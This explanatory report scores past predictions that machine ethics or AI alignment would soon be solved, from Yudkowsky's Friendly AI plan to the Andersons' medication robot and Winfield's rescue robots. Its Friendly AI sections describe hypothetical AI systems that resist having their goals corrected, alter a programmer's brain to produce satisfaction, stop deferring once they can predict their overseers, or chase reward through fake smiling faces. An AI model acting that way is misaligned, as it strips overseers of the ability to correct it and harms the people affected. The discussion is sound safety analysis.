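# The Track Record of Predictions That Machine Ethics Would Soon Be Solved

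## What it would mean for machine ethics to be solved, and how a prediction is scored

Machine ethics is the field of research on making machines act by ethical standards. It took shape under that name in the early 2000s, and researchers held its first symposium in 2005. AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or more broadly what is good for people. Since about 2000, researchers in both fields, and some of the companies and agencies that fund the work, have said that machines with dependable ethics already existed, were close, or would arrive by a certain year. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what they had promised, because "an ethical machine" can mean anything from a modest goal to an enormous one.

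### Which principles, and how to make a machine follow them

Machine ethicists began by asking which principles a machine should follow. They rejected the most famous answer, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as fiction that fails as a working code, and turned to moral philosophy. One candidate was act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the greatest net good for everyone it affects. This theory is easy to program. For each possible action, the program multiplies the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability, then adds up the results. Suppose a nursing robot could wake a patient for a pill. Waking causes mild displeasure (−1) for a tenth of a day, with certainty, which comes to −0.1. The pill has a 30 percent chance of sparing the patient two days of serious pain (+2), which comes to +1.2. The total is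 +1.1, so the robot should wake the patient. It was harder to decide whether a machine should reason this way at all, because under the same arithmetic, sacrificing one person for the comfort of many can count as the right action.

Alignment researchers start with the more basic question of how to get a machine to follow any principle at all. Developers of modern AI mostly train a system to score well on a numerical target instead of writing rules into it, and the target is only a stand-in for what they want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe crimes that have not happened yet, so developers train the software on past arrests, which reflect where the police went at least as much as where the crime was. A heavily policed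 district produces more arrests, the software sends more patrols there, and the next round of data makes the district look even worse. Even if the developers had a good principle in mind, they did not train the software to follow it.

Machine ethics and alignment overlap. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, includes in alignment both the technical question of how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them and the normative question of which values to encode. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, doubt that the two fields fundamentally disagree, and note that a machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent by machine ethicists' own standards. The separation was partly social. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), the fields developed largely apart for two decades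 and have only recently begun to converge. The record of one field therefore bears on the other, though someone who has found a good principle for a robot may have learned very little about how to make a trained network follow it.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor (2009), provides a scale that helps to identify what a given machine has achieved. The scale starts with ethical impact agents, which are machines whose actions do good or harm whether or not anyone planned it. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders.

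Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's example is a cash machine that pays out the right amount, though nothing inside it resembles a moral principle. Explicit ethical agents apply general moral principles across many kinds of situation and resolve conflicts between them reasonably. Moor had to use fictional or imagined examples for this kind, namely Asimov's robots and a relief robot that would decide whom to help first after a hurricane. Full ethical agents, such as ordinary adult humans, can do the same and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something).

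Moor thought researchers should try to build explicit agents, and wrote that they were "still some distance" from sophisticated ones. He also expected a robot's competence to vary by decision and situation. Because people disagree about moral verdicts, he preferred to test a robot by asking it to justify its choices rather than by counting how often it agreed with humans. That test is difficult for a machine that learned from rewards, which may, as Knoks and Slavkovik note, have no real justification to offer except that the action maximised its reward.

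In practice, most of the difficulty lies in distinguishing implicit agents from explicit ones. Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, examined robots whose builders had called them ethical or "minimally ethical" and found that they worked only in quite constrained settings. Sharkey suggested that some of them might be implicit agents, like the cash machine. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a deeper version of this criticism. On a weak reading of "machine ethics", a machine can have an ethics without having anything people would normally accept as one, while on a strong reading there may currently be no machines that have one.

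### What "solved" can mean

The meaning of "solved" can vary widely, even for a single robot. *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 Scientific American article by computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot can remind them again, accept the refusal or notify an overseer. It chooses by weighing the good the medicine would do, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to decide.

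In the narrowest sense, the problem is solved if the robot reminds and reports at the right moments. That would be a real achievement, but the task has only a handful of options, and most ethicists would agree about the answers. The robot would face a harder task in the day room, where two residents want the television remote and a third is in distress and asks for a nurse. The Andersons said a fuller version might one day manage scenes like these. Handling them, and whatever else comes up, would take broad moral judgement.

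Reliability is a separate matter. A robot that judges well 99.9 percent of the time and makes 200 decisions a day will still go wrong about once every five days, and an average score does not show whether the error is a late reminder or a missed emergency. If a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, ran the hospital instead, the worry would be whether the staff could still correct it or switch it off. A builder who announces an ethical robot may mean only that it handles reminders well, while a newspaper reader imagines a machine that can be trusted to run a hospital.

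The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written an unusually careful definition for the superintelligent case. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, requires that people

- avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, nobody manages to correct them, and they end up as the dominant actors on the planet;
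- gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI;
- actually build superintelligent AI agents;
- become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

In Carlsmith's terms, a world that never builds such agents has avoided the problem, and one that builds them and keeps control, but can safely use them only for something like mathematics, has handled it. The definition is also deliberately weaker than it looks. It does not require methods that would work on the most powerful AI physically possible, or that would let careful developers keep pace with reckless competitors. It also does not require safety to last forever, or even for the next few decades, or the AI to share human values completely.

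Nobody can solve alignment in this sense until a superintelligence exists, so anyone who announces a solution before then is either using a different definition or making a forecast. Solving it also would not guarantee a good outcome. For instance, one company might have safe access to its own system while someone else's is already out of control.

LaCroix thinks that talk of "solving" alignment is a category mistake, because alignment is always relative to somebody and always a matter of degree. LaCroix borrows from economics the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates work to another and cannot fully see or control what the other does. With AI, things can go wrong because the system has the wrong objective, because people cannot check what it is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. A system may therefore be well aligned for the company that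 sells it and badly aligned for others it affects. On this view, institutions have to manage alignment indefinitely. LaCroix does allow that narrow systems can come close to a solution, and cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a tightly specified target and few people with a direct stake in it.

Nate Sharpe put the objection in more everyday terms in a 2025 forum post, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*. He argued that no parent ever solves child-rearing, and nobody expects a paper containing the solution to geopolitical stability. One reader replied that if an automated system were generally competent at managing and negotiating such things, it would be fair to call that system the solution. The reply has some force against the parenting comparison, but it doesn't address whose interests the system would serve.

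The objection seems right against anyone who promises alignment with "human values" without specifying further. It applies much less to Carlsmith, whose definition does not require permanence or complete agreement and depends largely on whether people lose control of their machines, a question with a definite answer in clear cases. It hardly applies to the pill robot. A scorer can still learn from the objection that a claim of success has to specify the task and the people it is supposed to serve before anyone can check it.

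### Four kinds of claim

Speakers also commit themselves to very different degrees, and it would be unfair to mark them all the same way.

An existence claim states that someone has already built an ethical machine. The Andersons wrote that theirs was, to their knowledge, "the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions". Such a claim can be checked immediately by examining whether the machine does what the claim describes and, separately, whether that should be called "ethical". Most disputes over existence claims are about the second question.

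An in-principle claim is a statement that ethical machines are possible, with no date attached. Moor made one in 2009, writing that robots might one day make ethical decisions well, even if only in a narrow range of circumstances. Neither the seventeen years since then nor any further delay counts against him. One clear success would prove such a claim right, but only an argument that ethical machines are impossible could prove it wrong. People who make only in-principle claims will therefore have a flattering record almost regardless of how the research goes.

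A deadline goal is a public commitment to solve a problem by a date. In July 2023 OpenAI set itself the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which puts the deadline in July 2027. In the same announcement, it called the goal incredibly ambitious and conceded that success was not guaranteed. A team can miss a goal without having misjudged anything. If the benefit is large enough, a team may sensibly pursue a goal it thinks it has a 20 percent chance of reaching, and teams whose estimates are accurate will miss such goals four times in five. But OpenAI also said it was optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem, and that judgement could turn out to be wrong.

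A dated forecast says that something will probably happen by a given date. An invented example is "By 2032 care robots will probably settle disputes between residents as fairly as a good nurse does." Missing a forecast counts against the forecaster's judgement, though "probably" leaves room for bad luck, whereas missing a goal need not. A prediction that something will happen "soon" is not a dated forecast. The Andersons expected robots to become commonplace "soon" in assisted-living homes, so a critic could not have declared them wrong in any particular year.

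### Scoring

Five outcomes cover the cases.

- Met: what the claim described exists or has happened, by the date if there was one.
- Partly met: an identifiable part of it has happened, or it happened late, or only in a narrower setting than the claim covered.
- Not met: the date passed without it, or the machine turns out not to do what its makers said.
- Still open: the date lies ahead, or there is no date and nothing has settled the matter.
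- Cannot be scored: the wording is too vague for a supporter and a critic to agree on what would count.

This report scores each claim as worded, including its hedges. The Andersons are scored on their claim about a robot that applies a principle to medication reminders, not on what a reader might infer from a headline like "Robot Be Good".

For a group of predictions there are two summary measures. The hit rate is the share that came true. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. They can point in opposite directions, as with three imaginary forecasters who each make ten predictions:

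| Forecaster | Probability given to each prediction | Number that came true | Hit rate | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 8 | 80% | good |
| Ben | 10% | 1 | 10% | good |
| Cleo | 90% | 5 | 50% | poor, overconfident |

Ben has by far the worst hit rate, but a listener who took Ben's numbers at face value would have been better prepared than one who believed Cleo. Ten predictions are also very few for judging how well calibrated a forecaster is, and nobody can judge it from one. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten unrelated events an 80 percent chance will get six or fewer right about one time in eight, by luck alone.

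People who make claims about ethical machines have rarely attached probabilities to them, so calibration mostly can't be measured and the hit rate has to be used instead. The hit rate is misleading if different kinds of claim are counted together. Ambitious goals with deadlines lower it without showing bad judgement, while claims that something is possible in principle can't be counted as failures because they have no deadline.

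The well-documented cases since 2000 are also an incomplete sample. They come largely from people and companies prominent enough for others to check up on them, and a conspicuous failure tends to attract more writing than a modest success or a project that quietly stopped. Suppose 40 of 100 claims came true, but later writers checked only 20 of the 100 and found that 4 had come true. The documented hit rate would be 20 percent, and the real one 40 percent. The bias could also run the other way, because builders like to publicise what worked, and nobody can calculate the correction without the missing claims.

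## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a friendly AI, from 2000

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders intended to do this themselves. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document of almost 280 pages, Yudkowsky (2001) described himself as the institute's only available expert on friendliness and its expected lead researcher once coding began.

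He used "friendly" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The AI had to stay friendly after rewriting itself to be far more capable than its makers, so he ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being stupid or misinformed.

### When the AI would arrive

Yudkowsky and others on the mailing lists he posted to called the arrival of such a machine the Singularity. An AI that could improve its own code would get better at improving it, and he thought this would most likely lead to an extremely fast takeoff to superintelligence.

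Yudkowsky's dates varied considerably. In a 1996 essay, he calculated 2021 from trends in computer hardware, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 2000, set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005, though he did not regard the target as the most likely date. He also wrote that the institute would like to finish around 2008.

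In early 2001, in a message headed *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky explained why he now estimated earlier dates. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected. He had also begun to ask how soon he would need to do things to get them done before the Singularity. That question is sensible for planning, but it biases a forecast towards earlier dates.

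Yudkowsky made his clearest forecast that October in *Re: Posthuman Politics* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described a probability curve for the date of the Singularity. The curve peaked in 2008–2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and 2020. It assumed that there was no nuclear war or similar upheaval and that a Singularity Institute existed. The next day he put 90 percent of the probability between 2005 and 2020, and extended the range to 2025 if there was no organised effort. He called it absurd to project a Singularity in 2050, and added, "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong." In January 2002, in *Re: When Singularity?*, he repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 and said 2008–2015 was more likely than the rest of it.

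This forecast had a date and a probability, and it was not met. No AI had improved itself into a superintelligence by the end of 2020, or by the end of 2025. A single miss is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, and people still dispute whether his early errors are a fair sample of it. His scorn for later dates looks worse than the miss. If a takeoff happens now, it will be in a period to which he gave at most a 10% probability.

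In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and the AI's skill at rewriting its code, and has "no link whatsoever" to how much friendliness the system contains. His dates therefore applied to a disastrous takeoff as well as a good one, and were not a forecast that the ethics would be ready.

He did think friendliness was the smaller job, and expected even a project in a hurry to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI. But he also argued that faster computers would make AI easier to build without making friendliness any easier, so building AI would eventually require less genius than making it friendly. This argument has proved more accurate than his predicted dates. Developers later built much more capable systems largely by using more computing power, but this did not give the systems dependable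 values.

### A machine that could be wrong about its own goals

Yudkowsky thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and most of the design is about surviving them. He described three problems: content, or getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly; acquisition, or getting it to learn friendliness; and structure, or getting it to want to learn. Acquisition was probably the hardest, but he reasoned that anyone able to build a dangerously intelligent AI would already have solved the general problem of learning, so he concentrated on structure. For content, he assumed a working rule based on people's own choices, under which the AI should not cause pain, death or alteration that someone has not agreed to, and should try to fulfil requests.

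An AI that is certain of its goals will resist correction, even without malice. Suppose it has three goals and the programmers want to delete the third. If the AI blocks the change, its future self will pursue all three goals, and if it allows the change, only two. Blocking the change therefore serves its current goals better. Telling the AI to maximise the programmer's satisfaction with its goals does not solve the problem. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, an AI with that patch offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

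His remedy, "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its current goals as hypotheses about something outside itself. Whatever the programmers say about friendliness then counts as evidence, in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. In his worked example, an AI starts out 90 percent sure that some action X is friendly. It also expects the programmers to comment on most actions and seldom to mislabel one. Out of 100,000 possible worlds that fit these beliefs, the numbers come out as follows:

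| What the programmer says | Worlds where X is friendly | Worlds where X is unfriendly | Chance that X is friendly, given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single sentence from the programmer is enough to overturn one of the AI's confident beliefs. The programmer's silence about an action is slight evidence that the action is friendly, because programmers are more likely to remark on unfriendly actions than on friendly ones.

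The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the AI's current description of friendliness, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of being friendly. In most decisions, doubt about the description affects every option equally, so it doesn't change which option is best. It matters when one option is to lock the programmers out, because the AI would then lose its best chance of discovering what the description gets wrong.

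The next step was to let the AI correct the programmers. Yudkowsky wanted it to learn both their moral judgements and the causes of those judgements, which he called "shapers". Suppose a programmer tells a traffic-control AI that cars should keep left, because she wants fewer accidents and wrongly believes that driving on the left is safer. If the AI has learned her reason as well as her instruction, it can keep the aim of preventing accidents, correct the factual belief and send the cars to the right. Programmers would mark a judgement as an "anchor" when they felt sure that something was wrong but could not fully say why. If their stated argument later proved wrong, the AI would look for a better reason before dropping the judgement.

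A third layer, "causal validity semantics", applied the same treatment to the AI's own design. Yudkowsky compared it to typing "friendly" and getting "frqendly". Someone who knows what the typist meant to write can see that the q is an accident and correct it. The AI would likewise treat its code as its programmers' attempt to carry out their intentions, and would repair anything that had gone wrong in the attempt, whether a bug, a bit flipped by radiation or a mistaken theory of goals. It could even discard the whole architecture in *Creating Friendly AI* if the programmers later found a better one.

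Such a machine would rewrite nearly everything about itself, so its design had to keep its purpose stable. Yudkowsky proposed that it treat its description of friendliness as an approximation of something outside itself, and pursue that outside thing. It would then gain nothing by storing an easier goal under the label "friendliness", as it could if it pursued whatever the label held. It would also treat the programmers' corrections as useful information, whereas a machine pursuing a fixed description would refuse them. As a further protection, the AI would use its whole network of principles to judge each one, so that an arbitrary or corrupted principle would stand out.

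Yudkowsky concluded that an AI with this structure and enough content could correctly handle any moral or philosophical problem that any human could. He called this conclusion "still very tentative" and expected it to be more reliable after "a year or two", once people were "actually building research Friendly AI systems". This is the closest the document comes to a timetable for the ethics.

### What nobody could have built from it

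A programmer could have coded one safeguard straight away, a counter of the improvements a system makes to itself. If a system that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day suddenly makes 50,000, it stops improving itself and alerts the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, the system shuts down. Yudkowsky recommended the counter for any self-improving program, though he called it a makeshift.

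The rest of the design assumed an AI that already understood a lot. In the example with the 100,000 worlds, the machine has to know what a programmer is, that programmers have knowledge, and that the sentences they type express it. Yudkowsky left all that to a companion theory of general intelligence, and warned that his diagrams resembled an AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind. He also saw that a number labeled a probability might not function as one. If a goal merely gets stronger or weaker when certain events occur, the system may end up pursuing those events. He gave no test for telling which kind of system someone had built.

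Yudkowsky was even vaguer about shapers. The AI would find them by questioning people and inferring the reasons behind their answers, but he gave no procedure for the inference. He would not have been surprised if a young AI's guesses were useless, and he allowed that its knowledge of shapers might still be "basically useless" when a takeoff first became possible. In that case, the programmers would have to ask the AI to slow down while they caught up.

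Yudkowsky also had to decide which human reasons should count. He proposed overlaying the traits that all humans share. He argued that selfish desires would largely cancel out because each person's desires favor a different person, while altruism would add up like the light in a laser beam. Where people differed over basic fairness, the majority view would prevail. The proposal describes an answer more than a method of finding one, since it includes no way to measure the traits and no demonstration that the sum would settle on a single morality. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "still slightly shaky" on the related question of where valid moral reasons ultimately come from.

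The plan's most serious weakness is that the AI loses its reason to accept correction when it is most powerful. It defers to its programmers because they may know something it does not, but once it can predict everything they might say, their words add no information. Yudkowsky recognised this point and called it the "Bayesian Boundary". Beyond it, he expected the AI to act on whatever the programmers would have said for valid reasons. That works only if the AI has already learned which reasons are valid, and a mistake there is exactly what the programmers would need to correct.

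### Hibbard's simpler proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a much simpler idea in his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the machine and human unhappiness punished it. Researchers in 2001 already knew how to start on the first stage, but no one knew how to start building shapers.

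In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine might collect the most reward by filling the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, and that training examples of happy and unhappy people would not rule this out. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed a needlessly poor version of the idea.

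Hibbard had a valid point about the pictures, but his reply does not fix the proposal. A machine can know that a picture is not a happy person and still make pictures if its reward mechanism counts them, so understanding what people value is separate from acting on it. Even a flawless recogniser of happiness would not rule out the possibility in Yudkowsky's 2001 dialogue, where the AI produces real satisfaction by altering people's brains.

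### What the institute did instead

The institute never began coding its friendly AI. It started in July 2001 with a new programming language, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky was still hoping in April 2003 to find "extremely bright programmers", and planned a book on rationality to attract them. In 2004 he published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a new account in which a friendly AI should aim for roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The institute did help found an open-source AI project, OpenCog, in 2008 under its research director, Ben Goertzel. It later gave the project less emphasis, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

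Yudkowsky later rejected this early work, telling readers to regard anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the writing of a different person who happened to share his name. That includes both *Creating Friendly AI* and the October forecast, though he repeated the forecast's dates in January 2002. His disavowal does not change how the claims should be scored, but it affects how much they should count against the later Yudkowsky.

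The official mission changed more gradually. From 2007 it was to develop safe, self-modifying AI and build a community of researchers, and from 2010 it was to develop the theory of such systems. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and adopted the broader mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It would now build such an intelligence itself "as necessary". That April its director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would shift from public outreach to mathematical research.

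Some of this mathematics took up a question that the 2001 design had answered only in words: how a system can verify that its rewritten self will keep its aims. An obvious standard is that the system replaces itself only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. But if the successor also acts on proofs, the original has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot establish in general that the things it proves are true. The original could therefore approve a successor that used weaker rules of proof than its own, but not one that used the same rules, so each rewrite would lose some reasoning power. MIRI's researchers described this obstacle in 2013 and found partial ways around it. Their work was progress because it turned a vague worry into a problem that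 mathematicians could work on, but it was still a long way from a design.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that a line of research it had begun in 2017 and kept mostly private had largely failed. Neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. This verdict did not extend to the mathematics that MIRI had published earlier. By 2024 the institute was putting policy and public communication ahead of research.

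The plan to build a friendly AI by about 2010 therefore scores "not met". Yudkowsky also expected other people to be building research systems of this kind within a year or two, but they were not. His estimate that friendliness would take at most a tenth of the effort cannot be scored, because nobody has built the AI he had in mind. His tentative claim that a machine with this structure could handle any moral problem a human can cannot be scored either, because he described the structure too loosely.

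## Laboratory robots described as ethical, 2010 to 2018

Unlike the Singularity Institute, Michael and Susan Anderson had a working machine by 2010, because they had chosen a far smaller problem. That October, they announced in Scientific American a robot that reminded people to take their medication. It was a Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics.

The Andersons wrote that, "to our knowledge", no earlier robot had relied on an ethical principle. They called the robot a "first demonstration" that could choose among only a few options, described their results as preliminary, and wrote that the study of machine ethics was "only at its beginnings". The publicity was bolder. The print edition of Scientific American ran a diagram under the heading "The first ethical robot" and a photo caption that left out "to our knowledge". UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*,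 a news story from Susan Anderson's university, made the much larger claim that the couple had "programmed a robot to behave ethically".

### Learning a rule from four cases

The principle predated the robot. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) began with the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is weightier in a given case, beyond consulting one's intuition. The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen wanted a program to learn such a procedure from examples.

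Their program, MedEthEx, handled a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction) for each of three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for instance because the patient is misinformed, under pressure or irrationally afraid. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal, the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The researchers trained the program on four of them. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

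| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in denial about the cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, probably out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

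The researchers took the right answers from the work of bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views they believed reflected a general consensus.

To get from cases to a rule, they used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical conditions that fit every positive example of a relation and no negative one. The relation here was "this action is ethically preferable to that one". The four right answers were the positive examples, and the same four cases with the actions swapped were the negative ones. The program subtracted one action's scores from the other's and looked for minimum differences that separated the two groups. In the rule it found, an action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

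- its autonomy score is at least 3 higher;
- its harm score is at most 1 lower, its benefit score at most 3 lower and its autonomy score at most 1 lower;
- its harm score is at least 1 higher and its autonomy score at most 2 lower;
- its benefit score is at least 3 higher and its autonomy score at most 2 lower.

A health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or forfeit a large benefit.

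A simpler program would have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the results, but no set of weights reproduces these four judgements. The chemotherapy judgement requires harm and benefit together to weigh more than autonomy, while the antibiotic judgement requires them to weigh less than three quarters as much as autonomy. Conditions with thresholds avoid this contradiction.

The rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases, though a bioethicist could have worked out all 18 by hand. The researchers were more interested in having stated a principle that Ross's theory lacked, and they noted that it supported his view that avoiding harm counts for more than doing good. The rule is also easy to inspect, because a reader can trace each of its four conditions to a case in the table. In *The Robot's Dilemma*, a feature for the journal Nature (Deng, 2015), the Stanford lecturer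 Jerry Kaplan worried that nobody can tell why a learning program arrives at a particular ethical rule, but that worry has less force here.

### From the rule to the pill

The Andersons put the principle into Nao with one change of scene: the robot had to decide when to remind a patient and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. For each medicine, the overseer had to enter

- the time to take it;
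- the greatest harm that missing it could cause;
- how long that harm would take to occur;
- the greatest good it could do;
- how long it would take to lose that good.

The robot calculated from these entries how the scores changed over time. In an invented example using the 2006 scales and conditions, an anti-seizure medicine is due at noon and the patient refuses it. The doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2, reached after eight hours, and no separate benefit. In this example, the harm builds up evenly and the scores move in whole steps.

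At noon the patient has not yet been harmed. Notifying the doctor scores 0 for harm and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the patient alone scores 0 and +1. The second condition favours leaving the patient alone, and none of the four favours notifying. By four o'clock the harm is halfway to its maximum, so notifying scores +1 for harm and doing nothing scores −1. Notifying is now 2 higher on harm and still 2 lower on autonomy, which meets the third condition, so the robot e-mails the doctor. If the medicine were a mild painkiller with no harm at stake and a maximum benefit of 1, the gap in benefit would never exceed 2. The fourth condition requires a gap of 3, so the robot would never report the refusal.

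People supplied nearly all the moral content. The designers chose the duties, the scale and the training cases, and the doctor judged how dangerous a missed dose would be. The robot kept time, did the subtraction and acted on the result.

The Andersons' 2010 principle also no longer covers whether a refusal is fully autonomous. They assumed a competent adult, and the doctor's entries don't include the patient's reason for refusing. MedEthEx would have accepted the refusal of the man with religious objections to antibiotics, whereas Nao would presumably have reported him. An e-mail is a mild intrusion, and the doctor can still respect the refusal, but a human then has to resolve the hardest part of the original dilemma.

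The Andersons' claim, as they worded it, scores "met" because the robot relied on an ethical principle and nobody seems to have produced an earlier one that did. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. The magazine's heading, "The first ethical robot", is too vague to score.

### A robot that kept others out of a hole

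In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, worked with Blum and Liu to test whether a robot could protect others by simulating what was about to happen, rather than by using duties or a panel of ethicists. They used robots about the size of a hockey puck, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The A-robot, named after Asimov, could detect the hole, but the H-robot, which stood in for a human, could not.

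Every half second, a simulator predicted the results of the A-robot's possible next moves. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate about 30 moves for ten seconds each. The program then rated the danger to each robot.

The researchers explained the idea with an example in which a person walks towards a hole and each outcome is rated for danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or veers left, it is safe but the person falls in (0 for the robot, 10 for the person). If it drives straight ahead, both fall in (10 for both). If it veers right, it bumps into the person before they reach the edge (4 for both). Under the rule, the robot picks the move that is least dangerous for the person, so here it veers right. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks the safest move for itself.

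When one H-robot was in danger, the A-robot drove into its path every time, and the H-robot's own collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. Deng reported dozens of test runs.

Then the researchers sent two H-robots towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, the A-robot saved at least one of them about 58 percent of the time and both 9 percent of the time. It saved neither in a little over 40 percent of runs, sometimes because it headed between the two until it was too late to reach either. The rescues also depended heavily on chance. The H-robots never started at exactly the same moment or from exactly the same spots, so the simulator often flagged one as in danger slightly before the other, and the A-robot went to that one.

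Winfield and colleagues sensibly left out a tie-breaking rule, which would have been easy to add, because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. The simulator could predict who would fall, but a person had to decide who mattered more. The robot also relied on an external tracking system for everyone's position and a separate laptop to run the simulator. The researchers had programmed the arena's layout in advance, so the robot could not have responded if the layout changed.

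In his blog post *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and denied that it was ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept. Taken as the claim that there is a machine that sometimes risks itself to protect another, this scores "met".

A year later, his remarks to Deng were more general. He said that five years earlier he would have answered no if asked whether people could make ethical robots. "Now I don't think it's such a crazy idea," he said. This is a cautious claim about what is possible in principle, though news stories can easily turn such a remark into a prediction. He gave no date and did not specify how ethical the robots would be, so the claim is still open.

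Winfield himself soon found a reason for caution. He and Dieter Vanderelst built a robot that watched another robot, again standing in for a human, play a game in which one of two choices won a reward. The first version waved its arms if the player headed for the wrong choice. Sharkey recounts that they then programmed a competitive version, which got to the prize first and blocked the player, and an aggressive version, which sent the player the wrong way. They concluded that it is just as possible to program such a robot to be unethical as to be ethical.

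To help someone, a robot must predict what will help them, and it could use the same prediction to cheat them. Most of the engineering went into prediction. Whether the robot behaved ethically depended on how its program ranked the predicted outcomes, and anyone with access to the code could change that ranking. A good laboratory demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how the same design would behave under someone else's control.

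### Is a narrow domain enough?

Sharkey's review, which first appeared online in 2017, credited the Andersons' and Winfield's projects with running on actual robots, unlike most work in the field. Sharkey found that such systems worked only in narrow domains and suggested describing them more plainly, the Andersons' as a system for reminding patients and Winfield's as work on safety. The review also reported an objection from Miller and colleagues, who hold that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them afterwards and do better next time. Winfield's robot kept no record of its rescues, so it had learned nothing from earlier runs by its thirty-third.

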